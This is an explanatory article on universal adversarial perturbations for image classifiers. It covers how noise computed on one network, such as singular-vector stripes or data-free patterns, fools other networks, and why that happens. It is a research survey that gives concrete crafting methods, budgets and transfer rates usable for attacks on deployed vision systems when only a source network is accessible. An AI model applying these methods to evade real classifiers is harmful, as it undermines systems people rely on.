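# Testing one neural network with structured noise taken from another

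## What does it mean to test one network with noise taken from another?

A neural network that labels photographs can change its label when somebody adds a faint pattern to the picture, even one too weak to bother a human viewer. Testers can therefore probe such a network with little effort by adding patterns to many pictures and counting the labels that change. The patterns can come from a different network, which is mostly of interest when the tester cannot look inside the network under test.

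Khrulkov and Oseledets (2017), in *Art of singular vectors and universal adversarial perturbations*, tested three well-known image networks with noise made from one of them. They computed a pattern that disturbs the output of ResNet50's first layer as much as possible. Such patterns from early layers tend to look like fine stripes and edges, much like the small detectors in those layers. Khrulkov and Oseledets scaled the pattern so that no pixel value changed by more than 10 on the usual brightness scale of 0 to 255, added it to 50,000 photographs, and compared each network's labels before and after. ResNet50 changed its label on 44% of the photographs. VGG-16 and VGG-19, which have a different design and weren't used to make the pattern, changed theirs on 39% and 38%.

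The small drop from 44% to 39% makes the stripes seem to transfer somewhat better than they do, because the VGG networks are easier to disturb. Patterns computed on VGG-16 and VGG-19 themselves reach 52% and 60%. Still, stripes computed on one network disturbed two others.

### Classifiers, filters and features

An image classifier takes a picture and returns one label from a fixed list. For most of the networks discussed here, the list is the 1,000 categories of ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. The network receives the picture as a row of 150,528 numbers, three colour values for each of 224 × 224 pixels. It computes a score for every category and returns the category with the highest score. Training adjusts the network's weights to lower its loss, a number that measures how far its predictions are from the correct labels.

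A convolutional network, the usual kind for images, starts with filters, which are small grids of weights that it slides over the picture. At each position, it multiplies the weights by the pixel values underneath and adds up the products. *Almost for Free* (Warnecke and Rieck, 2026) starts from the Sobel edge detector, a filter that engineers wrote by hand decades ago. One of its two grids has the rows (1, 2, 1), (0, 0, 0) and (−1, −2, −1). On a wall with brightness 100 everywhere, the sum is 400 − 400 = 0. Where the pixels under the top row are at 100 and those under the bottom row are at 50, the sum is 400 − 200 = 200, so the filter responds to an edge. Raising the wall's pixels under the top row by 5 and lowering those under the bottom row by 5 changes the sum from 0 to 40, though hardly anyone would notice the difference in the picture.

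Different networks learn surprisingly similar filters from data. Co, Muñoz-González and Lupu (2019) point out in *Sensitivity of Deep Convolutional Networks to Gabor Noise* that networks trained on natural images learn filters resembling colour blobs and Gabor kernels, which are short runs of stripes that fade out from a centre. A feature is a pattern that some part of a network responds to, such as edges and stripes in early layers. Researchers also use the word for a direction in the space of activations, the numbers that a layer passes on to the next.

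### Perturbations, and what it means for one to transfer

The perturbation is the pattern δ added to the picture x. The network receives x + δ, with any value below 0 set to 0 and any value above 255 set to 255.

A tester can compute a fresh δ for every picture, or look for a single δ that works on most pictures. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues, in *Universal adversarial perturbations*, introduced the name "universal" for the single pattern. The practical difference is large. A per-image perturbation means solving a new problem for each photograph, with full knowledge of the network, whereas applying a universal one to a new photograph takes one addition. The usual score for a universal perturbation is its fooling rate, the share of pictures X on which the network f changes its answer:

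$$\text{fooling rate} = \frac{|\{x \in X : f(x+\delta) \neq f(x)\}|}{|X|}$$

Other papers call this quantity the evasion rate or the attack success rate, though some count it differently, as explained below.

The source network, which many papers call the "surrogate", is the one the tester computes the perturbation on or takes it from. The target is the network under test. A perturbation transfers when it also changes the target's output. *Quantifying the Risk of Transferred Black Box Attacks* (2025) defines transferability in much the same way, and adds that the two networks may differ in architecture and training data.

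*Procedural Noise Adversarial Examples for Black-Box Attacks on Deep Convolutional Networks* (Co, de Maupeou and Muñoz-González, 2018) distinguishes universality, which concerns many pictures, from transfer, which concerns many networks. A perturbation can have either property without the other, though the ResNet50 stripes have both to a fair degree. Transfer can also be stronger in one direction than in the other. In tests by Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues, a universal perturbation computed on VGG-19 changed 53.6% of GoogLeNet's answers, while one computed on GoogLeNet changed only 39.8% of VGG-19's. A statement that "perturbations transfer between A and B" is therefore incomplete without the rate for each direction.

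### Random, structured and gradient-based perturbations

Random noise is the baseline. In the 2019 paper, Co and colleagues move each pixel value up or down, with equal probability, by the full amount allowed, which is called the perturbation budget and written ε.

Structured noise has a regular pattern. Some of these patterns come straight from a formula. Gabor noise scatters copies of a small striped patch across the image. Tsuzuku and Sato (2018), in *On the Structural Sensitivity of Deep Convolutional Networks*, use a simpler pattern, a single wave that covers the whole image with stripes of one width and direction. The ResNet50 pattern is also structured, but its structure comes from a network. To make it, Khrulkov and Oseledets needed the derivatives of ResNet50's layers and nothing from the VGG networks. All of these patterns can be made without the target network's gradients.

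Gradient-based attacks work from the loss. For each pixel value, the gradient gives the direction in which a small change would raise the loss, and by how much. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, throw away the amount, keep the direction and move every value by the full budget:

$$\delta = \varepsilon \cdot \text{sign}\left(\nabla_x J(\theta, x, y)\right)$$

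J is the loss, θ is the network's weights, and y is the correct label. The calculation takes one backward pass through the network.

A single unit that adds up n weighted inputs shows why this has more effect than random noise of the same size. If the weights have average size m, matching the sign of every weight moves the total by εmn. Random signs mostly cancel. Their expected effect is zero, as Goodfellow and colleagues note, and with weights of equal size the typical shift is about εm√n. For 150,528 inputs, √n is about 388, so matching the signs moves the total about 388 times as far as a typical random draw. Real networks are not linear and shouldn't be expected to show that ratio, but the example suggests that ε alone determines little of the noise's effect.

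The iterative version takes many small steps, while the one-step formula takes a single large one. After each step it clips the picture so that no pixel value differs from the original by more than ε, and it recomputes the gradient at the new position. In *Adversarial examples in the physical world* (2016), each step changes a pixel value by 1. Both attacks need the gradient of some network, which can be the source. The tester computes δ on the source and tries it on the target.

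### Levels of access

A tester's options depend on how much access the target's owner allows. With full, or white-box, access, the tester can read the weights and compute gradients directly. With query access, the tester can only submit pictures and see the network's replies. *SoK* (Suya, Suri and colleagues, 2023) sorts 164 published attacks on image classifiers by the knowledge they require, and subdivides query access by whether the reply contains only the winning label, scores for the top few labels, or scores for all of them. With scores, the tester can estimate a gradient by changing the input slightly and recording how the scores change.

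A tester may be unable to query the target network while creating a perturbation, but have full control of another network, the source. Awad, Mohamed and Gomaa (2025) work under this condition in *Defense That Attacks*. They generate each perturbation entirely on the source and only then test it on the target.

The tester has even less access in what Li and Guo (2020) call the no-box setting, in *Practical No-box Adversarial Attacks against DNNs*. The tester cannot query the target and has neither its training set nor any information about it, but does have a few dozen relevant pictures and trains a small network on them. *Practical No-box Adversarial Attacks with Training-free Hybrid Image Transformation* (2022) uses no training at all. Its method weakens the fine detail in a photograph and adds fine detail from tiled geometric figures such as concentric circles or squares.

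Papers use different names for these settings. Co and colleagues (2018) call testing through a source network "grey-box", while Awad and colleagues call it "black-box". The attack taxonomy from NIST (2025), the US standards institute, has separate headings for white-box attacks, black-box attacks and transferability. In the broad sense of "black-box", the tester has neither the target's weights nor its gradients.

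How a pattern was chosen matters as well as how it was made. Tsuzuku and Sato's wave comes from a formula, but they picked its frequency by trying all the frequencies on the networks in question and averaging the results, so the choice depended partly on queries. The ResNet50 stripes didn't depend on the VGG networks at all. Training data also matters, and most source networks in the literature learned from the same data as their targets or very similar data. Suya and colleagues found no published attack designed for a tester who has many pictures that only partly resemble the target's training data, and they suspect that this is the most relevant case in practice.

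### How large is a perturbation?

The size of the noise is commonly measured in two ways. The first is the budget ε, the largest change to any single value. Papers report it on different scales, so 10, 10/255 and 0.039 can all mean the same budget. Goodfellow and colleagues allow 0.25 on images of handwritten digits, which is about 64 on the 0–255 scale and far larger than the budgets used for noise meant to go unnoticed in photographs.

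The second is the peak signal-to-noise ratio, PSNR, which Warnecke and Rieck use. It comes from image compression, its unit is the decibel, and a higher figure means a fainter perturbation. For a colour picture of width w and height h,

$$\text{PSNR} = 10 \cdot \log_{10}\left(\frac{3wh \cdot 255^2}{\|\delta\|_2^2}\right)$$

where the denominator is the sum of all the squared changes. If every value moves by exactly ε, that sum is 3wh·ε², and the formula shrinks to 20·log₁₀(255/ε). This gives 28.1 dB at ε = 10, 26.5 dB at ε = 12 and 20 dB at ε = 25.5.

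The conversion holds only when every value moves by the full ε. A smooth wave that peaks at ε spends most of its length below the peak, which makes it 3.0 dB fainter. Noise with values spread evenly between −ε and ε is 4.8 dB fainter. (These figures ignore the clipping at 0 and 255.)

| ε (0–255 scale) | Every value moves by ε | Smooth wave with peak ε | Values spread evenly from −ε to ε |
|---|---|---|---|
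| 10 | 28.1 dB | 31.1 dB | 32.9 dB |
| 12 | 26.5 dB | 29.6 dB | 31.3 dB |
| 16 | 24.0 dB | 27.1 dB | 28.8 dB |
| 20 | 22.1 dB | 25.1 dB | 26.9 dB |
| 25.5 | 20.0 dB | 23.0 dB | 24.8 dB |

So two perturbations with the same ε can differ by almost 5 dB, and this can affect how often they fool a network. When Tsuzuku and Sato squared off their wave, so that every value was plus or minus ε, its fooling rate on GoogLeNet at ε = 10 rose from 34.6% to 44.1%. At ε = 20, however, the rate fell by about a percentage point on two of the other networks. Conversely, two perturbations with the same PSNR can differ in their largest change to any one pixel, because PSNR averages over the picture. Warnecke and Rieck run their main comparisons at 20 dB, which means a root-mean-square change of 25.5. Their success rates therefore cannot be compared directly with the 39% from the opening example, where no value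 changed by more than 10.

*A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) states that a larger ε generally makes an attack more successful and more visible, but the size of the effect varies from case to case, so one cannot simply correct for a difference in budget. Tsuzuku and Sato added one fixed wave to the inputs of four ImageNet networks and got fooling rates of 35% to 50% at ε = 10 and 62% to 76% at ε = 20. The rates for random noise rose from 8–12% to 15–20%. Doubling the budget multiplied the wave's rate by 1.8 on GoogLeNet but by only 1.5 on VGG-16, which started higher and had less room to rise. Comparing random noise at ε = 20 with the wave at ε = 10 would also badly understate the wave's advantage. It is safest to compare only perturbations that the same experimenters tested at the same size.

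### Deciding what counts as a failure

A fooling rate is the share of pictures for which noise changes the network's answer. Accuracy under attack is the share the network labels correctly with the noise added, and the two measures can give very different results. In 2018, Co and colleagues counted any wrong label after the noise as a success. By that measure, random noise at ε = 16 had a median success rate of 27.0% on the network Inception v3, but Inception v3 mislabels 22.3% of the pictures without noise. In their 2019 paper, they counted only changed answers, and random noise at ε = 12 had a fooling rate of 13.2%.

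Subtracting the clean errors from the 2018 figure leaves 4.7 points, which looks too small next to 13.2%, given that the noise was stronger. This is likely because many changed answers aren't new errors. The fooling rate also counts pictures that go from one wrong label to another, or from a wrong label to the right one.

Awad and colleagues report the target's accuracy, so lower numbers in their tables mean stronger transfer. With ordinary training for both source and target networks and ε = 16, average accuracy falls to 32.9%. The corresponding error rate of 67.1% again includes pictures that the targets would have got wrong without the noise. Testing only on pictures that the network labels correctly without the noise avoids this problem, and Suya and colleagues describe this as the implicit practice in the attacks they surveyed. Every changed answer on those pictures is a wrong answer,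 so counting changed answers and counting wrong answers give the same result.

Fuzzing runs this kind of test in an automatic loop. A fuzzer takes an input that the system handles normally (the seed), alters it (the mutation), runs the system on the result, and applies a rule (the oracle) to decide whether the output is wrong. It saves the inputs that fail and repeats the process. In the ResNet50 example, the seed is a photograph, the mutation adds the stripes, and the oracle requires the label to stay the same. This oracle needs no human labels, so it scales to millions of pictures, but it assumes that the perturbation doesn't change the correct answer. Co and colleagues (2018) use the cap on ε as a proxy for that assumption. They note that the proxy is imperfect because broad bands are more visible than fine ones at the same ε. Once the bands are strong enough to make a person hesitate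 over the picture, a changed label is no longer clearly a mistake.

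## Why would one network's features disturb another network?

The stripes in the opening example came from ResNet50 alone, yet they changed 39% of VGG-16's answers. The obvious explanation is that both networks contain stripe detectors, so a pattern that strongly excites the detectors in one also excites those in the other. The evidence for this is good in the earliest layers of convolutional networks. How a response in the first layer leads to a wrong label is less clear, and researchers disagree about it.

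### Shared early filters

In 2014, Yosinski and colleagues concluded that convolutional networks form Gabor filters and colour blobs in their early layers whatever the task or dataset, and that deeper layers specialise. *Convergent Learning* (2015), however, reports that separately trained networks learn some features reliably and others only in some runs.

Gavrikov and Keuper (2022), in *CNN Filter DB*, compared filters on a much larger scale. They collected more than 1.4 billion 3 × 3 filters from 647 networks, some of which they had trained themselves, across 11 tasks and 71 datasets. They divided each filter by its largest weight, so that only its shape remained, and described the shape by nine coefficients. The distributions of these coefficients barely differed between tasks or between kinds of training picture. The main exception was a type of network that learns to tell generated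 pictures from real ones, whose filters looked almost random. When Gavrikov and Keuper retrained a small ResNet from different random starting weights, the distribution was nearly the same each time.

This is weaker support for shared stripe detectors than it may seem, because two networks can have the same mix of filter shapes even if no filter in one closely matches a filter in the other. Among classifiers, models also differed most in the first and last layers, whereas they are usually thought to differ most only in the last. The collection leaves out larger filters, such as the 7 × 7 ones in the first layer of a standard ResNet, where Gabor shapes are easiest to recognise.

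The training pictures may matter too. *Untrained CNNs Exceed Backpropagation in V1 Alignment at High Evaluation Resolution* (2026) examines small networks trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of 32 × 32 pixel pictures. Their first-layer filters are patches of opposing colours without clear stripes. Filters from ordinary training score 1.99 on a measure of how stripe-like they are, and filters with random weights score 1.73, with standard deviations of about 0.5.

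In *Transferable Universal Adversarial Perturbations Using Generative Models*, Hashemi, Bär and colleagues (2020) compared layer outputs across networks. Each filter in a layer produces a grid of responses called a feature map. The researchers averaged all of a layer's feature maps into one and measured its structural similarity to the corresponding average in VGG-16. The structural similarity index is 1 for identical images and near 0 for unrelated ones.

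| Layer | ResNet-152 and VGG-16 | ResNet-18 and VGG-16 | VGG-19 and VGG-16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.57 | 0.58 | 0.94 |
| Second | 0.17 | 0.29 | 0.85 |
| Third | 0.07 | 0.15 | 0.77 |
| Fourth | 0.05 | 0.06 | 0.72 |
| Fifth | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.77 |
| Sixth | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.60 |

The steep fall for the ResNets is partly due to counting layers from the input. Six layers are more than a third of VGG-16 but about 4% of ResNet-152, so the sixth layers of the two networks are hardly comparable. The first-layer figures are probably biased in the other direction, because an averaged map from the first layer still resembles the photograph.

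Kapoor, Srivastava and Khosla (2025), in *Bridging Critical Gaps in Convergent Learning*, avoided the counting problem by comparing every layer of one network with every layer of another. They fitted a transformation, such as a rotation, from one layer's activations to the other's and measured how well the results correlated. For copies of the same ResNet or VGG trained from different starting weights, the correlation was highest in the earliest layers and fell with depth, but stayed above 0.5. Pairs of different architectures showed the same trend. Nearly all of the agreement appeared during the first pass through the training data, long before accuracy levelled off, so it seems to come more from the statistics of photographs and the design of the networks than from the finished solution to the task.

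Networks were also compared on 17 sets of pictures unlike the training data. Their early layers still agreed closely, but their deeper layers agreed less as the pictures became stranger. A photograph with added stripes is also unlike the training data. If the result holds for such photographs, the early layers of source and target should still respond alike to the stripes, while the later layers may not.

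### Do vision transformers share these features?

A vision transformer cuts the picture into square patches and repeatedly mixes information between them, whereas a convolutional network slides small filters over the picture layer after layer. The two still seem to learn some of the same features. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) describes 6,600 labelled features from three transformers. They include the edges, curves and coarse textures familiar from convolutional networks, along with features that depend on position in the picture. In *From Colors to Classes* (2025), both the convolutional network ResNet50 and the transformers tested progress from colours through textures to objects, though ResNet50 has more units for textures.

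The direct comparisons agree less well. *Representational Similarity via Interpretable Visual Concepts* (Kondapaneni, Mac Aodha and Perona, 2025) split each network's activations into recurring visual concepts and tested how well one network's activations could predict the other's concepts. Similarity was highest in the early layers and fell with depth, apart from a slight rise at the end. The first 25 or so layers of a ResNet-50 corresponded best to the first three or four of a small transformer. *Similarity of Processing Steps in Vision Model Representations* (Mahaut and Baroni, 2026) also found that layers at similar relative positions are the most alike, but strong differences remained, and transformers changed their representations more gradually from layer to layer. *Contravariance Theory* (2026) describes the vision literature as broadly supporting this ordering, in which early layers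 match early layers and late layers match late ones. However, *Representation Potentials of Foundation Models for Multimodal Alignment* (2025), a survey, cites a 2021 comparison with the opposite result, in which convolutional networks and transformers diverged in early layers and converged in later ones.

These findings are probably compatible. The 2021 comparison looked at the overall arrangement of a layer's activations, but a perturbation from one network can disturb another even if they share only a few detectors. Two layers could differ in most respects and still both respond to fine vertical stripes. The concept comparisons therefore seem more relevant here, but they are indirect evidence because none of them tested a perturbation.

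Adversarially trained networks are a clearer exception. Their developers add perturbed pictures to the training data so that the networks learn to resist them. Gavrikov and Keuper (2022), in *Adversarial Robustness through the Lens of Convolutional Filters*, compared 71 such networks with ordinarily trained networks of the same designs. In the first layer of the resistant networks, many filters only compute a weighted sum of the colour channels at a single pixel. Gavrikov and Keuper think that these filters, together with the step that sets negative responses to zero, act as thresholds that remove small changes. Stripes that excite an ordinary first layer would have much less effect there. This first-layer finding comes from networks trained on small pictures, because the comparison left out the larger first-layer filters of the ImageNet networks.

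### How much could a matching pattern gain?

A short calculation shows how much a shared filter could matter. It is an illustration and not a result from the literature. Take a filter with n weights w₁, …, wₙ, sitting at one position in the picture. A pattern that matches the sign of every weight, as in the one-step gradient attack, changes the filter's response by

$$\sum_i w_i \cdot \varepsilon\,\text{sign}(w_i) = \varepsilon \sum_i |w_i| = \varepsilon\|w\|_1$$

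Random signs again cancel on average. The variance of the change is the sum of the separate variances ε²wᵢ², so the standard deviation is ε‖w‖₂, where ‖w‖₂ is the square root of the sum of the squared weights. For the Sobel filter, the matched pattern changes the output by 8ε and random signs typically change it by 3.5ε, a ratio of 2.3.

Larger filters gain more. If the weights follow a Gaussian distribution with mean zero and standard deviation σ, their average absolute value is σ√(2/π), and the ratio of the matched response to the typical random one is about

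$$\frac{\|w\|_1}{\|w\|_2} \approx \frac{n\sigma\sqrt{2/\pi}}{\sigma\sqrt{n}} = \sqrt{\frac{2n}{\pi}}$$

A 7 × 7 filter on three colour channels has 147 weights, which gives 9.7. A 3 × 3 filter on three channels, the size VGG-16 uses, has 27 weights, which gives 4.1.

Now apply the same pattern to a filter v in the target network. Suppose that v has the same size as w and that their weights are jointly Gaussian with correlation ρ. On average, the sign of wᵢ then predicts vᵢ only to the extent of ρ, and the whole ratio shrinks in proportion:

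$$\frac{\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_i v_i \cdot \varepsilon\,\text{sign}(w_i)\right]}{\varepsilon\|v\|_2} \approx \rho\sqrt{\frac{2n}{\pi}}$$

At ρ = 0.3 this is 2.9 for a 7 × 7 filter, so even a loose resemblance gives the borrowed pattern about three times the effect of a typical random draw. Individual pairs of filters would scatter around this figure with a standard deviation of about 1. At ρ = 0.1 the average advantage is down to 1.0, no more than random signs often achieve by luck. (The value 0.3 is an assumption, not a measurement.)

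Among other things, the sketch leaves out that a filter slides across the picture, so a pattern that matches it at one position is out of step at the next. If the pattern consists of stripes, moving the filter by half a period reverses the sign of the response. This matters less when the stripes cover the whole picture, because a target filter whose stripes are offset from the source's will match them a few pixels further along. The step size, or stride, also differs between networks. VGG-16's first filter moves one pixel at a time, ResNet50's moves two, and that of a common type of vision transformer moves 16. A network with a large stride skips most positions, possibly including those with the best match. Filters of different sizes also cannot match weight for weight.

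Normalisation layers then rescale each channel, so a large response may have little effect in a channel that varies widely. Later layers may amplify the disturbance or discard it. Hashemi and colleagues trained a generator network to produce universal perturbations with ε = 10 and tested these on the same classifiers they had trained it against. Training it only to produce a strong average response in the first layer gave patterns that changed just 7.0% of the answers, averaged over four networks. The usual classification loss alone gave 84.7%, and a mixture of the two objectives gave 91.3%. The ResNet50 stripes also target only the first layer, but they reached 44% on their own network. Khrulkov and Oseledets made them by maximising the change in the layer's whole output, whereas Hashemi and colleagues averaged over feature maps before measuring the response. The kind of first-layer response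 therefore seems to matter at least as much as its size.

### Do universal perturbations carry features of their own?

Some universal perturbations make a network give most pictures the same label. In *Data-free Universal Adversarial Perturbation and Black-box Attack*, Zhang, Benz and colleagues computed one for VGG-16 with ε = 10. They adjusted the pattern to make the network's scores for a picture as different as possible with and without it, without specifying a target label. The pattern changed VGG-16's answers for 97.4% of ImageNet's 50,000 validation pictures, and the network labelled 90.1% of all the pictures "brain coral".

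Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues had already noticed such dominant labels in 2016. They suggested that these labels "occupy large regions in the image space", meaning that an unusually large share of all possible images would be labelled, for example, "brain coral". That would make these labels easy to reach from almost any photograph.

Zhang and colleagues used random noise to test whether a label's share of the perturbed pictures reflects the size of its region. If it did, brain coral would take up more space than the other 999 labels combined, and noise in a random direction should usually lead there too. But noise strong enough to change 42.7% of the answers left only 50 pictures, or 0.1%, with that label. The validation set contains 50 real pictures of each category, so brain coral had no net gain.

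The argument assumes that the size of the region is the only cause of the effect and that a label's share is proportional to the size of its region. Zhang and colleagues state these assumptions openly, but Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues never made them explicitly. Adding random noise to photographs also tests only images close to them. A region could be enormous elsewhere, or lie close to most photographs in a few directions that random noise almost never takes. The test is still strong evidence against the simple version of the claim, in which the region labelled brain coral surrounds ordinary pictures on most sides.

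A second result is harder to explain by large regions. Zhang and colleagues computed new patterns using training pictures from a single category. These worked nearly as well, and repeated runs on the same category usually produced the same dominant label. When they switched to another category, the dominant label changed, even though the network and its regions stayed the same.

Their own explanation is that the pattern itself contains features the network responds to. When they gave VGG-16 the pattern without any photograph, the ranking of its scores was almost the same as the average ranking for photographs with the pattern added. They also compared responses layer by layer. In the first few layers, the response to the perturbed picture was more like the response to the clean photograph, but in most later layers it was more like the response to the pattern alone. The first-layer calculation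 above cannot capture this change.

The idea comes from *Understanding Adversarial Examples from the Mutual Influence of Images and Perturbations*, an earlier paper by much the same group. In it, Zhang, Benz and colleagues treated all 1,000 of a network's scores as a description of what it detects in an input. They fed VGG-19 an input a, an input b and their sum, and calculated how strongly the scores for the sum correlated with those for each part. As a check, they added together 1,000 pairs of ordinary photographs. In 445 cases the network gave the sum the label of one of the two photographs, and in 96% of those cases, that photograph's scores were also the ones that correlated more strongly with the sum's.

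When a photograph was combined with Gaussian noise, the photograph dominated the result. But when it was combined with a universal perturbation designed to produce the label "sea lion", the perturbation dominated, and the correlation with the photograph's scores fell close to zero. A universal perturbation without a chosen label also dominated, though less completely. Perturbations computed for a single picture, however, acted only in combination with that picture. On their own, they produced scores that had little to do with the final result, as noise would. The feature explanation is therefore about universal perturbations, not all adversarial attacks.

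If the pattern and the photograph compete, photographs with strong patterns of their own should keep their labels most often. Zhang and colleagues found that the pictures whose labels survived tended to have many edges, high contrast or repeated elements. These pictures also overlapped heavily between networks, even though each network was tested with a perturbation computed for it. On VGG-16, 1,309 pictures kept their labels, compared with 4,890 on ResNet-152, and 1,035 kept them on both. If survival were independent between the two networks, the expected overlap would be about 128. Some of the overlap may come from pictures that are easy to classify.

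### The geometric explanation

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues favour an explanation based on the geometry of decision boundaries rather than on features. A classifier's decision boundary is the surface in the space of pictures where the winning label changes. The shortest perturbation r(x) that moves a photograph x to the boundary meets it at a right angle. If the boundaries near different photographs face in similar directions, a single perturbation can move many photographs across.

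In the 2016 paper, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues checked this on CaffeNet, an early ImageNet network. They collected the shortest perturbations for many photographs and found that a small number of directions accounted for most of them. A random combination of the 100 main directions changed nearly 38% of the answers on new photographs, while random noise of the same length (an average of about 5 per colour value) changed 10%.

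Similar orientation turned out not to be enough to explain the much higher rates of purpose-made universal perturbations. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2017), in *Analysis of universal adversarial perturbations*, added curvature. Someone who walks parallel to a flat wall never reaches it, but if the wall bends round in front of them, they soon run into it. The paper proves that small universal perturbations exist when the boundaries near most photographs bend inwards along a shared set of m directions. If the distance to the boundary is 1 and the curvature is at least κ, a perturbation of length of about

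$$\frac{1}{\kappa\sqrt{m}} + \frac{1}{\sqrt{\kappa}}$$

is enough, up to a factor that depends on the desired fooling rate. Stronger curvature means a shorter perturbation. Random noise in a space of d dimensions needs a length of roughly √d, or about 388 for a colour picture of the usual size.

To test the theory, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues used 100 pictures to find the most strongly curved directions of LeNet, a small network trained on CIFAR-10. Random combinations of these directions fooled LeNet on nearly 85% of new pictures, and were only a fifth as long as ordinary random noise has to be to fool it on most pictures. Their 2016 algorithm does about as well but needs at least 2,000 pictures. The result strongly supports the theory because the procedure never searches for a pattern that fools the network.

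Different networks also seem to share some of the curved directions. The main ones for LeNet lay at small angles to those of another CIFAR-10 network, and directions computed on CaffeNet were mostly curved inwards for VGG-16 too. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues attribute the transfer of universal perturbations to this overlap. The evidence for that explanation is rather thin, consisting of angles for a few networks and some example cross-sections of the boundary.

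The two explanations may describe much the same thing. In *With Friends Like These, Who Needs Adversaries?* (2018), Jetley, Lord and Torr moved pictures along directions of high curvature and recorded the class scores. The further they moved a picture, the higher the score of one class rose, until it overtook the rest. They found that the scores hardly changed along flat directions, and concluded that the curved directions are the features a network uses to identify classes. Zhang and colleagues accept that universal perturbations behave like features of a class, but say that their own account doesn't depend on curvature. They produce their perturbations without measuring it.

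### What does each view predict about transfer?

Both views predict more transfer between similar networks, so ordinary transfer rates are weak evidence for choosing between them. In the 2016 tests by Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues, a pattern computed on VGG-16 changed 73.1% of VGG-19's answers and 63.4% of ResNet-152's. The higher rate for VGG-19 fits the similarity maps in the table above, but 63.4% is high given that the averaged maps of VGG-16 and ResNet-152 have almost nothing in common by the fifth layer. Either the maps leave out much of what the networks share, or a common first layer is enough for much of a perturbation's effect to transfer.

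On the feature view, if the pattern carries a feature that both networks recognise, the target should often give the perturbed pictures the same dominant label as the source, or a related one. The boundary theory requires only that the label change, and does not specify the new label. It also predicts that almost any combination of the source's strongly curved directions will transfer, whether or not it looks like stripes or textures, provided that the target's boundaries curve the same way. On the feature view, a combination that activates nothing in the target should fail there, however well it works on the source.

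A tester who receives the target's scores can check part of this without seeing its weights. The tester submits the pattern on a plain grey picture and compares the scores with those for photographs with the pattern added. If the two sets of scores rise and fall together, as they did inside VGG-16, the target is probably responding to the pattern as a feature. The geometric explanation is harder to check because it requires the second derivatives of the target's scores. A tester without access to the network could only estimate these from a very large number of queries.

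## How is a perturbation extracted from a network's layers, and how well does it transfer?

Khrulkov and Oseledets made the ResNet50 stripes using only the derivatives of one layer and a few dozen photographs. Some later methods use no photographs, and others train a second network to generate the pattern. The best now fool convolutional networks of a different design on more than 70% of pictures, but the rate depends heavily on the method and the source network.

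### The singular-vector method

Let f_i(x) be the output of layer i for a picture x. A small pattern δ changes that output by approximately

$$f_i(x+\delta) - f_i(x) \approx J_i(x)\,\delta$$

where the Jacobian J_i(x) is the matrix of derivatives of every output of the layer with respect to every pixel value. Khrulkov and Oseledets look for the pattern that makes this change as large as possible over a batch of photographs x_j:

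$$\max_{\delta} \sum_j \|J_i(x_j)\,\delta\|_q^q \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|\delta\|_\infty = \varepsilon$$

The solution is a generalised singular vector of the stacked Jacobians, hence the method's name. The objective sums the size of each output's change raised to the power q, so a higher q gives more weight to the outputs that change most. Most experiments used q = 10 and the same 64 photographs for every network.

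They find the pattern with the power method, which repeats one step until the pattern settles. If J is the stack of all 64 Jacobians and v is the current pattern, the step is

$$v \leftarrow \text{sign}\left(J^\top \psi(Jv)\right), \qquad \psi(z) = \text{sign}(z)\,|z|^{q-1}$$

and at the end they multiply v by ε. Apart from a constant factor, the expression inside the outer brackets is the gradient of the objective. Each round is therefore a one-step gradient attack at full budget, aimed at a layer's response instead of the loss. The objective is convex, so no round can lower it, though the procedure may stop at a pattern that is only the best in its neighbourhood. The outer sign function also means that practically every pixel value moves by exactly ε, which makes the pattern as strong as the budget allows.

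The stacked matrix for an early layer of VGG-19 would take up about 30 terabytes if written out. Automatic differentiation computes the products with J and its transpose without forming the matrix, and 30 rounds on 32 photographs take about a minute on one graphics card.

ResNet50's best pattern came from its first layer, while the best patterns for both VGG networks came from the second pooling layer, which follows four convolutional layers. Khrulkov and Oseledets describe their patterns as edge-like and note that several look surprisingly similar to published visualisations of GoogLeNet's first layer, which detects edges. The first layer is also where convolutional networks usually form Gabor filters.

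A bigger disturbance in a layer doesn't necessarily change more labels. On VGG-19, the pattern for a later layer produced a response of 3,064 per unit of budget and fooled the network on 52% of pictures, while the pattern for the pooling layer produced a response of 785 and fooled it on 60%. The layers differ in size and scale, so the raw responses aren't really comparable. A tester can't pick a layer from the responses alone and has to try the candidates on the source network.

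The VGG-19 pattern changed the most labels on all three networks. It changed 60% of VGG-16's labels and 47% of ResNet50's, compared with 52% and 44% for those networks' own patterns. A pattern from another network can change more labels than a network's own because the method does not maximise the number of changed labels.

### Fast Feature Fool and GD-UAP

Mopuri and Garg (2017), in *Fast Feature Fool*, dispense with the photographs. They feed the network nothing but the pattern and adjust it to excite K convolutional layers at once:

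$$L = -\log \prod_{i=1}^{K} \bar{l}_i(\delta), \qquad \|\delta\|_\infty \leq 10$$

Here l̄ᵢ(δ) is the mean activation of layer i after negative responses are set to zero. Because the loss depends on the product of these means, doubling the weakest layer's activation lowers the loss by as much as doubling the strongest layer's. In a sum, the layers with the largest activations would dominate. The optimisation starts from random noise, follows the gradient, and clips the pattern to the budget after every step.

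How much less effective a pattern is on other networks depends on the network it came from. Patterns from CaffeNet and VGG-F, two simpler networks, changed about 81% of their source network's answers but only 37% to 56% of other networks' answers. VGG-16's pattern was much weaker on its source, but its effect dropped less on other networks. It changed 47.1% of VGG-16's answers, 42.0% of VGG-19's and 34.3% of GoogLeNet's. Across five networks, patterns changed an average of 41.3% of answers on networks other than their source.

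The successor, GD-UAP, comes from Mopuri, Ganeshan and Babu (2018), in *Generalizable Data-free Objective for Crafting Universal Adversarial Perturbations*. It replaces the mean activation with the Euclidean length of the layer's output, and it corrects a mismatch in the earlier method. In a real test, the network receives a photograph with values from 0 to 255 and a pattern that changes them by at most 10. A pattern optimised alone may excite filters whose response the photograph then swamps. Mopuri and colleagues therefore add the pattern to random Gaussian images d, which have the average brightness of the training data and almost all their values between 0 and 255:

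$$L = -\sum_{d} \log \prod_{i=1}^{K} \|l_i(d+\delta)\|_2$$

They call this the range prior. It raised the fooling rate on VGG-16 from 45.5% to 63.1%, and on ResNet-152 from 29.8% to 37.3%. Using real photographs instead of the random images gave 77.8% and 66.7%, respectively.

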